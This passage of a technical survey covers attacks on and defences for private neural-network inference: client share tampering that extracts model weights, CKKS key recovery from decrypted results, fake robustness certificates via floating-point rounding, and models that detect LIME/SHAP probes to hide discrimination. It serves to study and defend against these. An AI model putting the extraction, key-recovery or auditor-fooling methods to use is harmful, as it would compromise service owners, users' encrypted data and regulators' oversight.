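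With standard training, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 classified 0.01% of the attacked images correctly with all its ReLUs and 0.12% to 0.58% with fewer. Both kinds of network failed almost completely, so this test cannot show which is more fragile. With adversarial training, the full network reached 51.18% and the reduced ones 44.95% to 47.04%. Removing ReLUs lowered accuracy on attacked images by four to six points, while adversarial training raised it by more than 40. Sarkar and colleagues had tuned the reduced networks mainly to preserve accuracy on unaltered images, which may explain some of the loss.

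Polynomials may have one advantage for a model's owner, because algebra can describe their decision boundaries exactly. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, use this to compute the distance from an input to the nearest change of class. For example, if the boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁² and the input is (0, 1), setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives three candidates for the nearest boundary point, at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = ±0.707. The last two are nearest, at a distance of 0.866, which is the certified radius. The method finds all the candidates, so it cannot overlook a closer one. But the number of candidates can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 variables instead of two.

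## Attacks on the encryption protocol through its queries and outputs

PI-Attack works only through the client's choice of input, but a client that takes part in every layer of the network can tamper with much more. In *MUSE* (2021), Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues showed that such a client can recover the model's weights exactly. They think clients are more likely to cheat than servers, because a service has one server but many clients, who have their own motives and can easily stay anonymous.

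### How a client switches off a ReLU

The attacked protocols compute the weighted sums with homomorphic encryption and the ReLUs with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Between these steps, the client and the server each hold a secret share of every inner value. Each share looks random, but the two add up to the value.

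Suppose a hidden unit's weighted sum is −3, the server's share is 50 and the client's is −53. The joint computation should apply ReLU to −3 and give the two parties new shares that sum to 0. A cheating client enters −43 instead of −53. The computation then applies ReLU to 7 and returns shares that sum to 7, such as 20 for the server and −13 for the client. The client subtracts 10 from its new share, and the next layer receives 20 − 23 = −3, as if there were no ReLU. The server can't detect this because it never sees the client's shares.

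A client that pushes every unit above zero, so that ReLU passes it unchanged, turns the network into a linear model. It can also push a unit so far below zero that ReLU blocks it. Using both methods, the client can work backward through the network from the last layer. It changes the inputs of the last layer one at a time and calculates that layer's weights from the scores. Then it blocks all but one unit in the layer before, and works out that unit's value from the score and the weight it already knows. If the service returns ten scores, the client can leave ten units unblocked and usually solve for all ten values at once.

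According to *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), this attack recovers as many weights per query as the model has classes, while the best attack on ordinary services needs about 200 queries per weight. For a model with a single output score, the new attack would therefore need about 200 times fewer queries, which fits the 24- to 312-fold savings that Srinivasan and colleagues measured. Srinivasan and colleagues also claim to have attacked networks 100 times deeper than earlier work did, which is harder to reconcile with the figures in *SEEK* of 10 layers for the new attack and 4 for the older one.

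Returning only the predicted class slows this kind of attack but does not stop it. Chen and Fan's client first finds an input for which two classes are tied, so that almost any disturbance inside the network breaks the tie. It then lowers one hidden value before the ReLU and adds the same amount back afterwards. If the value is 7, lowering it by 6 and adding 6 back gives 7 again, and the tie holds. Lowering it by 8 gives 0 after the ReLU and 8 after the correction, and the tie breaks. The largest shift that preserves the tie therefore equals the hidden value. The client can then change one of the layer's inputs by 1 and measure the hidden value again, and the change in that value is the weight on that input.

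Chen and Fan report fewer than 50 queries per weight and an average error below 0.03% for ResNet-18. But the network has about 11 million weights, so copying all of them would take up to 550 million queries, or 17 years at one query per second. If the service returned ten scores instead, the attack from *MUSE* would need about 1.1 million queries, or 13 days at the same rate.

### Binding the client to its shares

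Srinivasan and colleagues also designed Muse, a protocol that prevents the client from changing its shares. It extends Delphi, a protocol for honest-but-curious parties that does most of the cryptography before the client's input arrives. Delphi computes the ReLUs with garbled circuits, in which the server encrypts every step of the calculation and the client can run it only with keys that match its input. A client can cheat in Delphi by asking for the keys to a different share.

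Muse therefore attaches a tag to each share. In a toy version modulo 997, the server chooses two secret numbers, 17 and 4, and the share −53 comes with the tag 17 × (−53) + 4, which is 100. To use −43 instead, the client would need the tag 270, which it could only guess without knowing the 17. Real protocols use much larger numbers, so a guess almost never succeeds. The client receives the keys to the garbled circuit only if its share and tag match.

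On a network for CIFAR-10, Muse was about 21 times faster than Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that also resists malicious parties, and used 4.6 times less bandwidth. It still needed about 20 times as much communication as Delphi, although its running time appears from the charts to be only 2.2 times Delphi's. But Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SIMC 2.0*, put both computation and communication at 15 times Delphi's or more.

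About 99% of Muse's communication comes from the non-linear layers. In *SIMC*, Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2021) redesigned the protocol for these layers. According to Xu and colleagues, SIMC needs 28 to 33 times less communication than Muse for common activation functions and performs at least four times better overall. SIMC 2.0 shrinks the garbled circuit by another two thirds. It computes ReLU(t) by multiplying t by 1 if t is positive and by 0 otherwise, and uses the garbled circuit only to choose between 1 and 0. Together with faster weighted sums, this made it 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC on networks such as AlexNet and ResNet.

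Muse and SIMC 2.0 still trust the server to follow the protocol, and they do not restrict the client's choice of input.

### Why a single exchange is safer

Non-interactive encrypted prediction takes a single exchange of messages, so the client never holds a share of an intermediate value that it could shift. Xue and colleagues count this among the main advantages of fully homomorphic prediction over interactive protocols. The drawback is that the server must use polynomial activations or bootstrapping.

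The returned ciphertext can still reveal more than the answer. Suppose the applicant encrypts 3 and 4 with the toy cipher, as (100, 731) and (50, 388), and the lender computes a weighted sum with secret weights. She receives (350, 632), which decrypts to 176. That is 180 − 4, so the answer is 18 and the noise is −4. She chose the original errors herself, 1 and −2, so she has two equations:

3w₁ + 4w₂ = 18 and w₁ − 2w₂ = −4.

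The weights must be 2 and 3. Without the noise, she would have needed two queries. Xu and colleagues therefore require function privacy, meaning that a returned ciphertext does not reveal which function the server computed, even to the key's owner. The server can hide the old noise by adding an encryption of zero with much larger noise.

### Solving for the key

Noise can reveal information about the client as well as the server. In the toy cipher, the phone decrypts (100, 731) to 31 and rounds it to 3. CKKS, the scheme for real numbers, leaves out this rounding, so the phone would report 3.1. It treats the noise as another small error in an approximate calculation, which allows deeper computations before the server needs bootstrapping.

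Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that anyone who sees both the ciphertext and this result can recover the key. Multiplying 3.1 by ten gives 31, and subtracting it from the second part of the ciphertext leaves

731 − 31 = 700 = 100·s,

so s = 7. The rounded result gives only 731 − 30 = 701 = 100·s + e, with e unknown. The toy cipher allows just nine values of e, which an attacker could try in turn, but a real ciphertext contains thousands of unknown errors. Removing them means solving the learning-with-errors problem.

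Real CKKS keys are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but an attacker often needs only one ciphertext and its result to recover the key, because all the coefficients can be solved for at once. Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four open-source libraries, HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, with a key of 65,536 coefficients. They computed variances, logistic functions and exponentials on encrypted numbers, and ran each setting 100 times. They recovered the key every time in most settings, and a complete run took between a few seconds and a minute.

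The attack failed only at extreme settings, where the numbers were so large that floating-point rounding obscured the noise. Li and Micciancio argue that a slower method would work there too, but they did not implement it. More accurate software was generally easier to attack.

The client already has the key, so the danger arises only when someone else sees the result. Li and Micciancio give the example of hospitals that upload records encrypted under a common key and let an investigator request statistics. A single, seemingly harmless average could be enough to recover the key and decrypt every patient's record. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a similar risk when several data owners train a model together and one of them receives the finished model.

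### A security test that includes the results

CKKS had a valid proof of security under the usual test, indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). In this test, an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random, but never sees a decrypted result. The scheme passes if no practical attacker can tell which message was encrypted noticeably better than by guessing.

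Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter test, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. The attacker may also choose computations on the ciphertexts and see the decrypted results, provided that the exact answer would be the same for both candidates. If the candidates are the pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, she may see the decrypted sum, because it is 7 either way. An exact scheme returns 7, which she already knew, but CKKS might return 6.9 for the earlier ciphertext (150, 122). She then calculates 122 − 69 = 53 = 150·s modulo 997, which gives s = 7, and decrypts both numbers.

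The IND-CPA-D attacker is passive, because every ciphertext comes from a legitimate encryption or computation. The definition doesn't cover an attacker who can submit ciphertexts she constructed herself for decryption.

### Hiding the noise under more noise

The usual remedy is noise flooding. Before releasing a result, the owner of the key adds fresh noise that is much larger than the noise already in it. Li, Micciancio and two colleagues later used differential privacy to calculate how much is necessary. OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, uses a standard deviation of

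√(12q) · 2^(ν/2) × the estimated noise,

where q is the number of results to be released and ν is a security level of at least 30. For one result at ν = 30, the added noise is about 113,500 times the estimate, which costs about five decimal digits of accuracy. A hundred results require ten times more noise than one. This matters for software such as Narasimhan's, which decrypts a new sum in every round of fitting a model.

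The added noise protects the error only if the service estimates the error's size correctly. Suppose each ciphertext has an error of about 1. If the server adds a million different ciphertexts, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically about 1,000. If it adds the same ciphertext to itself a million times, the error is 1,000,000. A service that estimates 1,000 and adds noise a hundred times larger releases an error of 1,000,000, give or take 100,000. An attacker can divide this by a million to get 1, give or take 0.1, which rounds to the original error.

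Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, used this attack against OpenFHE in 2024. They encrypted zero, so the message stayed small, and added the ciphertext to itself 2⁵⁷ times by repeated doubling. With their settings, the added noise shrank to a standard deviation of about 0.1. In all 100 trials, one released result was enough to recover the key. Preparing the ciphertext took about three seconds, and solving for the key took about a minute.

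Measuring the noise in a trial run can be even less safe. When the key owner measured it for a small number of additions, such as 15, the attacker needed only 2⁴⁵ copies. Guo and colleagues conclude that services must base the added noise on the worst case, which reduces accuracy or requires slower settings.

An attacker can also average out fresh noise if the phone decrypts the same ciphertext repeatedly. Li and Micciancio suggested computing the noise from the ciphertext, so that repeated decryptions give the same result. Guo and colleagues bypassed this defence by requesting decryptions of two, three and more times the ciphertext, which produces different noise each time, and dividing each result by its multiple. However, this attack needed millions of released results against HElib with worst-case noise.

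The phone could instead round off the digits that contain noise. Nürnberger (2024), in *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, proposes a version of CKKS that does this. But a real number can lie close to a rounding boundary, where the noise determines whether it is rounded up or down. The rounded result then still reveals something about the noise.

### Exact schemes can fail too

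Li and Micciancio proved that exact schemes that pass the ordinary test also pass the new one, but their proof assumes that decryption is almost never wrong. In 2024, cryptographers pointed out that almost all competitive implementations of exact schemes have noticeable error rates, and they used the errors to recover keys.

In the toy cipher, the lender can recover the key even if the phone returns only rounded results. Suppose the lender knows that (100, 731) encrypts 3. The lender multiplies the ciphertext by 4, and the phone returns 12. This is correct, so 4 times the error e must be below 5, and e is at most 1. When the lender multiplies the ciphertext by 6, the phone returns 19 instead of 18, so 6e must be at least 5 and e is at least 1. The error is therefore 1, and 731 − 30 − 1 = 700 gives the key. Settings with enough room for noise prevent this attack but make the computation slower.

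### What the libraries do about it

Li and Micciancio told the developers about their attack in October 2020, before publication. The developers' responses ranged from warnings in the documentation to changes in the code, and new versions of HElib and PALISADE blocked the original attack.

According to Guo and colleagues, by 2024 Microsoft's SEAL ruled out sharing decrypted results, and Lattigo rounded them. OpenFHE offered noise flooding based on the newer analysis, while HElib and HEAAN had not adopted that analysis. HElib tracked the worst-case noise by default but let users replace it with their own estimate, which could make the key-recovery attack possible again. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) noted that there was still a lot of confusion about how to set up CKKS securely for a given application. A service therefore can't assume that sharing results is safe just because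 it uses a well-known library.

### Contesting an encrypted decision

Suppose the lender uses CKKS and the refused applicant copies the decrypted score or explanation into a complaint about the decision. The lender still has the ciphertext it sent her, so it may be able to calculate her key and read every form she encrypted with it.

The more numbers she sends, the more the lender can do. Li and Micciancio used all 32,768 numbers that their ciphertexts could hold. A single score reveals much less but may still be unsafe. An explanation with a value for every pixel of an image reveals more than a single score. The bare decision, "refused", reveals at most one bit.

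Her safest option is to send the figures on her form and ask the lender to recalculate the score without encryption. This reveals the contents of that form but not the key, because homomorphic encryption is designed to stay secure when an attacker knows some of the messages. If she has to send the decrypted result, the risk depends on how her phone prepares it.

| What she sends | When the key is safe from an honest-but-curious lender |
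|---|---|
| Unprocessed CKKS result | Never guaranteed |
| CKKS result with added noise | The noise covers the worst case and the total number of results she releases |
| Rounded result from an exact scheme | Decryption errors are practically impossible |

These conditions are not enough if the lender is malicious. Instead of an encrypted score, it could send her (987, 0), which the phone decrypts to 70 and rounds to 7. If she complains about her score of 7, she reveals her secret key to the lender. Neither rounding nor an exact scheme prevents this, because the lender did not compute the ciphertext honestly. She would need proof that the ciphertext came from the promised model before she revealed its contents.

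Using a new key for each application would limit the damage in every case, since the lender could then read only the form in dispute. But the applicant's phone would also have to send new auxiliary keys each time, and these can be far larger than the form.

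## Robustness certificates for hidden models and encrypted inputs

RobPI's noise made encrypted classifiers harder to attack, but Xue and colleagues showed this only by counting failed attacks. Noise can also be used to prove robustness. In randomized smoothing, the service adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. The size of the majority gives a certified radius, and the proof holds for any classifier.

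### From a majority to a radius

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every feature, and the winning class would get a share p of the votes if the service could try every possible noisy copy. An attacker then moves the input by a Euclidean distance r. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the share falls furthest when the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. In that case it falls to

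Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

the same expression that limited the averaged explanations earlier. The class keeps its majority while this is above ½, which means while r is smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) has a flat boundary at distance 0.436 from the input (1, 0.5, 1). With σ = 0.25, the proportion of noisy copies that keep the input's class is p = Φ(0.436/0.25) ≈ 0.96, and the formula converts this p back to the distance 0.436. No formula based on p alone could certify a larger radius, because the classifier might be linear, with its boundary at exactly that distance.

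The service has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true share only with a small error probability. If all n copies agree, the bound for an error probability of 0.001 is the value of p that satisfies pⁿ = 0.001, since any smaller share would produce a unanimous vote less than once in a thousand attempts. The following table uses σ = 0.25. Its last column assumes that the server processes the copies one at a time at 9.87 seconds each, the time Ke and colleagues needed for an encrypted CIFAR-10 image.

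| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.947 | 0.41 | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 2.7 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 11 days |

The first 128 evaluations each add about 0.003 to the radius, and the next 872 each add about 0.0002. The certified radius is smaller when the vote is split. If 960 of 1,000 copies agree, as one would expect for the linear classifier, the bound is about 0.94 and the radius about 0.38.

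More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the copies harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet photographs, the vote with σ = 0.25 was right for 67% of the images, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, it was right for 44%, and both right and certified to a radius of 3 for 12%. The certificate covers only the vote, so the network that classifies the copies may be as fragile as before.

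### Voting on ciphertexts

*Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduces Phoenix, which carries out the whole vote under CKKS encryption. The client uploads one encrypted input. The server copies it, adds its own random noise to each copy, and runs a network with polynomial activations on many copies at once. This produces an encrypted list of class scores for each copy, and the server must find the highest score in each list without seeing any of the scores.

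Phoenix does this with the sign function, which turns positive numbers into 1 and negative ones into −1. Suppose four classes have scores of 6, 9, 4 and 1. The server subtracts every other score from each score and adds up the signs of the differences, which gives each class its wins minus its losses: 1, 3, −1 and −3. Subtracting 2 leaves only the winner above zero. Taking the signs again and doing some simple arithmetic then gives 0, 1, 0 and 0, which is one vote for the second class. The server adds these lists to get an encrypted tally.

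The sign function isn't a polynomial, so the server has to approximate it. For example, the polynomial (3x − x³)/2 pushes positive numbers below 1 towards 1 and negative numbers above −1 towards −1. Applying it eight times in a row turns 0.1 into 0.998. Phoenix repeats higher-degree polynomials in the same way.

The last step is a statistical test. Computing a probability from the tally, as the usual version does, would be very difficult under encryption. But for a fixed radius, the result depends only on whether the leading class has enough votes, and the server can work out the required number in advance. For a radius of 0.68σ, the true share must be above 0.75. With 128 copies and an error of 0.001, the leading class then needs 111 votes. The server subtracts 110 from every tally and sets all classes except the leading one to zero. If the leading class won 120 votes, the client decrypts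 a 10 in its place and knows the prediction is certified. If the number is zero or negative, the service abstains.

The server has to choose the candidate class before it counts votes, because testing whichever class happened to do best would bias the result. Choosing by a second encrypted vote would take too many multiplications, so Phoenix averages the scores and picks the class with the highest average. If that class is the wrong one, Phoenix may fail to certify the prediction, but it cannot issue a false certificate as a result.

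The same method can certify a form of fairness if it adds different amounts of noise to different features. A lender might count applicants as similar if they differ by less than 5 thousand in income, 2 thousand in debt or one year in the job, with correspondingly smaller limits when several features differ at once. The lender then uses the three single-feature limits as the standard deviations of the noise. If the winning decision's true share is above Φ(1), or 84%, every similar applicant gets the same decision.

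### How approximation error enters the guarantee

The sign approximation works only for numbers between −1 and 1 that are not too close to zero. Outside that range it can fail badly. For example, the polynomial (3x − x³)/2 turns 3 into −9, and −9 into 351. The server rescales the scores to keep their differences in range, but it cannot check whether this worked, because it has only ciphertexts.

Jovanović and colleagues therefore set two conditions. For their network on MNIST, every score must lie between −80 and 60, and any two scores must differ by at least 0.0056. They counted how many test images violated each condition and calculated upper confidence bounds for the two rates. The total error probability is at most

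ξ = α + β_R + β_D,

where α is the error of the vote itself, β_R bounds the chance of a score out of range and β_D the chance of too many small gaps. They tolerate small gaps in up to 1% of the scores and raise the required share of votes by one percentage point to compensate. Jovanović (2022), in *Reliability Guarantees on Private Data*, gives the total error as around 1%. Because the two rates are estimates, the bound itself holds only with 90% confidence.

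Small gaps were common, but they mostly occurred between losing classes, where they don't affect the final decision. In a simulation that reproduced the approximations without encryption, the final decision matched that of an exact calculation for at least 99.97% of the test inputs. Tests under real encryption used about 100 inputs for each of three networks, and all the decisions matched.

This evidence applies to ordinary inputs. The bounds β_R and β_D rely on new inputs resembling the test images, and an attacker's input may not. If an attacker finds an image that pushes the scores out of range, the sign approximation can return almost anything, and ξ does not measure how often that happens. The theorem also leaves out CKKS noise, which Jovanović and colleagues keep small by other means.

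According to *Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2023), replacing ReLU with polynomials can substantially alter a network's output. A certificate for the original network may therefore be false for its encrypted version. Phoenix avoids this common problem because its votes come from the polynomial network that the service runs.

### Accuracy, time and data

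| Data | Accuracy | Share certified | Radius | Error bound ξ | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8% | 86.1% | 0.34 | 0.28% | 15 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.7% | 47.7% | 0.17 | 1.20% | 110 minutes |
| Adult (fairness) | 81.6% | 95.7% | set by the similarity limits | 0.14% | 7 minutes |

The networks were small. The MNIST network had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and the CIFAR-10 network had layers of 128 units and no convolutions, which explains its low accuracy. When Jovanović and colleagues tripled the noise level σ on MNIST but kept the radius at 0.34, the share of certified images fell from 86.1% to 44.0%.

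The times come from a 64-core machine in 2022 and exclude up to 15 minutes of preparation for each new client. In a detailed run on MNIST that took 856 seconds, running the network took 662 seconds, finding the highest scores took 157, adding the noise took 37, and counting and testing took less than one. Adding one more layer to the network raised the total to 1,935 seconds, partly because a deeper computation slows every operation on the ciphertexts.

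The client sends one ciphertext and receives one back, along with the unencrypted radius and error bound. With these settings, each multiplication a ciphertext must support adds about 2 MiB to its size, so an upload is probably tens of mebibytes. That is still much less than the client would upload with a separate ciphertext for each noisy copy.

### Who receives the certificate and who must be trusted

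Only the client, here the loan applicant, can read a Phoenix certificate. The lender therefore doesn't know which decisions were too close to certify and can't ask for a payslip in those cases. The applicant can't prove her result to an outsider either, since she could have invented the number she reports.

She also has to trust the lender, because the threat model assumes that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could encrypt a 10 in the place of its preferred class without running a network, or it could run a low-quality model. *Conan* (2026) presents a design that lets clients check how accurate the server's model is and whether the server computed the answer correctly.

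The applicant would not need to trust the lender as much if she added the noise to her own form, encrypted the copies and counted the decrypted votes herself. She would then rely on the lender only to run the same model on every copy. Jovanović and colleagues reject this arrangement because a client could choose unsuitable settings, by accident or on purpose, and the lender could no longer vouch for its guarantees to an auditor. The arrangement would also require more communication. If the service returned scores for every copy, the applicant would have more data she could use to replicate the model.

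### Proving that a secret network is stable

A model's owner may refuse to show it to auditors. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that lets the owner prove that a hidden network is stable around a given input. PANDA is based on CROWN, an existing method that certifies networks by bound propagation instead of sampling.

Bound propagation calculates limits on what a network can output for a whole range of inputs. Take a small network with one input x and the score

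0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

At x = 1 the score is 1.5, and the owner wants to show that it stays positive for every x between −1 and 3. Separate limits for the two ReLUs are not enough. The first is at least 0 and the second at most 3, so the score could apparently fall to −2.5. CROWN replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. The first equals x + 1 over the whole range. The second lies below the line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3), which is 0.75x + 0.75. The score is therefore at least

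0.5 + (x + 1) − (0.75x + 0.75) = 0.75 + 0.25x,

and this is never below 0.5. The lines work better because they keep track of the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x. In a deep network, CROWN calculates such lines layer by layer, each time working back to the input.

To hide the weights, the owner first publishes a commitment to them, then runs CROWN privately, commits to all the intermediate results and produces a zero-knowledge proof that they are consistent. The proof leaves out the slow search for good lines, since the verifier only needs to know that the lines are valid. For ReLU, an upper line is valid if it meets the curve at both ends of the range. For a smooth, S-shaped function such as tanh, the gap between line and curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope. The slopes match at no more than two points, so four checks are enough, including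 the two ends.

The verifier learns the input, the permitted change to each feature, the network's layout and the claim that no other class can overtake the predicted one. This suits an auditor who tests a hospital's model on public examples, but not a patient who wants to keep her X-ray secret. According to Zhong and colleagues, another recent system, SecureCROWN, hides both the input and the model but assumes that the parties follow the protocol.

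PANDA's main advance is that it can handle larger networks. Zhong and colleagues compared it with FairProof, an earlier system whose proving time grows exponentially with the number of units.

| Network | System | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, layers of 8 and 2 units | FairProof | 66.0 s | 0.02 s | 19 KB |
| Adult, layers of 8 and 2 units | PANDA | 34.9 s | 1.21 s | 4 MB |
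| MNIST, 20 hidden units | FairProof | did not finish | – | – |
| MNIST, 20 hidden units | PANDA | 22.8 s | 0.97 s | 3 MB |
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 1,024 | PANDA | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same layers with tanh | PANDA | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The networks in the last two rows have 2.9 million weights. CROWN without a proof took less than half a second on them, so adding the proof made the owner's computation take several hundred times as long. The comparison on Adult is based on a single test, for which Zhong and colleagues had to rebuild part of FairProof. The software they timed does not yet hide the weights. It uses simpler versions of the proof methods, and they estimate that the full versions would slow proving by a small constant factor.

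CROWN can fail to certify a stable network because its linear bounds are approximate. On a task that separates human from robot text, it certified 3 of 100 claims. The other 97 may be false, or they may be true but impossible to prove with CROWN's bounds. PANDA cannot prove or disprove them.

A valid proof also does not show that a customer's prediction came from the committed network, so the customer needs a separate proof of that. The model's owner can choose which certificates to publish, so an auditor should pick the inputs to certify.

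### When rounding breaks the proof

Both theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. PANDA's proof uses integers that represent rounded fractions. Suppose the exact lower limit on the predicted class's lead is −0.0004, so CROWN could not certify the prediction. Rounded to three decimals, the limit becomes zero and passes a check that it isn't negative. The cryptographic proof would then be correct for the rounded numbers, but it would not imply that the prediction is stable.

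Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. In their tests, the rounded limits differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3%, or 12.6% on the Adult network, where they used fewer digits. PANDA confirmed every certificate that CROWN had issued, but they tested it only on inputs that CROWN had certified, so the tests could reveal lost certificates but not false ones. They report that a competing system, Azkaban, proves that its rounding is safe, but with slower and larger proofs. It uses interval analysis, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number.

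Rounding can cause a problem for randomized smoothing. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built classifiers that use rounding to identify which input a noisy copy came from. For example, on a calculator that keeps three significant digits, such a classifier could subtract 0.823 from a number, add it back and answer "yes" if the number is unchanged.

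- Adding noise of 0.00512 to an input of 0.823 gives 0.828 after rounding. Subtracting 0.823 leaves 0.005, and adding it back gives 0.828, so the answer is "yes".
- Adding the same noise to an input of 0 gives 0.00512. Subtracting 0.823 gives −0.818 after rounding, and adding it back gives 0.005, so the answer is "no".

On a real computer with σ = 0.5, the classifier returned "yes" for practically all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The standard method certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though 0 is only about 0.82 away and the majority answer there is "no". The theorem fails because it relies on the two sets of noisy copies overlapping, and rounding errors make them distinguishable.

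Voráček and Hein extended this to images. They sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two classes and built a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on them, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that knew an agency's test images could combine such a classifier with a normal network and pass the test with fake certificates. The agency would find this especially hard to notice if the model stayed secret.

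Their remedy is a version of smoothing that accounts for rounding and adds almost no running time for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the usual method. Such accidental errors therefore seem rare, and the main danger is deliberate fraud. In Phoenix, the noise of CKKS would probably mask the rounding differences, but a dishonest server would have easier ways to cheat.

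### What a valid certificate leaves open

Phoenix's certified radius of 0.17 for CIFAR-10 is very small. If all 3,072 colour values of a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.17/√3,072 ≈ 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Jovanović and colleagues cite changes in lighting as a reason to want certificates, but this one would not cover brightening the whole picture by a single step. The untargeted version of PI-Attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average of 3.61, about 21 times the radius. With σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.95.

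The type of noise also determines the shape of the certified region, and so which changes it covers. Gaussian noise certifies a Euclidean distance, which gives little assurance about a picture shifted sideways by one pixel. With uniform noise, Jovanović and colleagues certified 62.1% of the MNIST images against changes that add up to less than 0.5 over all pixels. But the owner has to choose a measure in advance, and an attacker can choose a change that the measure handles badly.

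A certified answer can also be wrong. On the Adult data, Phoenix certified 95.7% of the predictions, while accuracy was 81.6%. If both figures describe the same predictions, at least 14% of people received a certificate for a wrong answer. Jovanović and colleagues call the 95.7% certified accuracy, but it includes every prediction on which the service did not abstain. The ImageNet figures from Cohen and colleagues include only correct predictions and are therefore more informative.

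The client also cannot determine from a certificate whether her input is genuine. If an attacker has already altered a picture enough to change its class, the service may certify the wrong class around the altered picture. The original is guaranteed to have the same class as the altered picture only if it lies within the certified radius.

Publishing certificates can help an attacker. If she sees a radius of 0.436 for the linear classifier, she knows exactly how far she has to move the input. For other models, she knows which small changes she need not try. Phoenix reveals more than a radius, because the client decrypts the number of votes above the required minimum. If that number falls from 10 to 6 after a small change to the picture, the change probably helped, and an attacker can continue in the same direction, as PI-Attack does with scores. Jovanović and colleagues explain that the server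 could hide the count with one more sign computation, but their implementation omits this step to save multiplications.

A sound certificate doesn't depend on secrecy. No attack inside the radius can succeed, however much the attacker knows, and she can find the region outside it by ordinary search anyway. The vote count is also a noisy guide, since the server draws new noise for every query. Phoenix takes 110 minutes per answer, so a search with 300 queries would take an attacker 23 days. Faster encryption will shorten that, so a service that doesn't need to show the count has good reason to hide it. The radius is harder to withhold, because a customer who doesn't know it cannot tell which changes her certificate covers.

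## Proving and computing explanations without revealing the model

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know why, and if the model is secret she has to trust the lender's explanation. The lender may have a reason to mislead her. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that she could use a truthful explanation in court as evidence of discrimination, so the lender may prefer one that nobody can contest.

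### A model that recognises the explainer

Suppose the loan form also asks for the applicant's sex, and the lender secretly refuses every woman. A regulator without access to the model's weights runs LIME on some applications. If LIME adds random noise to every entry, its altered copies contain values such as a sex of 0.37, which no real form has. The lender's software can refuse women when a form looks real and apply the ordinary loan formula when it looks artificial. LIME then reports 0.5 for income, −1 for debt, 2 for years in the job and 0 for sex.

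Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models of this kind. Each combined a discriminatory rule f with a harmless rule ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise.

They trained a random forest to tell real records from copies altered as LIME or SHAP would alter them. The rule f based its decisions only on race for the COMPAS criminal records and the data on 1,994 US communities, and only on sex for the 1,000 German loan applicants. The rule ψ used one irrelevant feature or, for the German data, the loan rate as a share of income. The table gives the share of test records on which the explanation shifted from race or sex to the harmless feature. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as f on real records.

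| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with f (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME agreed with f every time. SHAP's copies are probably harder to recognise because they keep some of the person's own figures and take the rest from typical records. When the detector mistakes real people for copies, the model applies the harmless rule ψ to them, so the owner loses some of the discrimination. SHAP also resisted the attack better when ψ used two irrelevant features. The attack then removed race from first place on only 67% of the COMPAS records and 71% of the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which spreads the attribution over several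 features.

Models built to fool LIME still fooled it when its settings were changed, but they did not fool SHAP. An auditor can also test for discrimination without LIME or SHAP. The lender gains nothing from the deception unless its model discriminates on real applications, so the auditor can compare approval rates for real men and women, or submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in sex. Other work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), tries to repair the explainers.

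### A committed model and shared randomness

A dishonest lender has easier options than training a detector. It can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or run LIME correctly a hundred times with different random copies and show the applicant the most flattering result. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof to prevent both without revealing the model's weights.

Before any customer applies, the lender publishes a commitment to its weights. The network's layout is public, and LIME's settings are either public or covered by a commitment too. With each decision, the lender sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the decision and the explanation both came from the committed weights by the agreed procedure.

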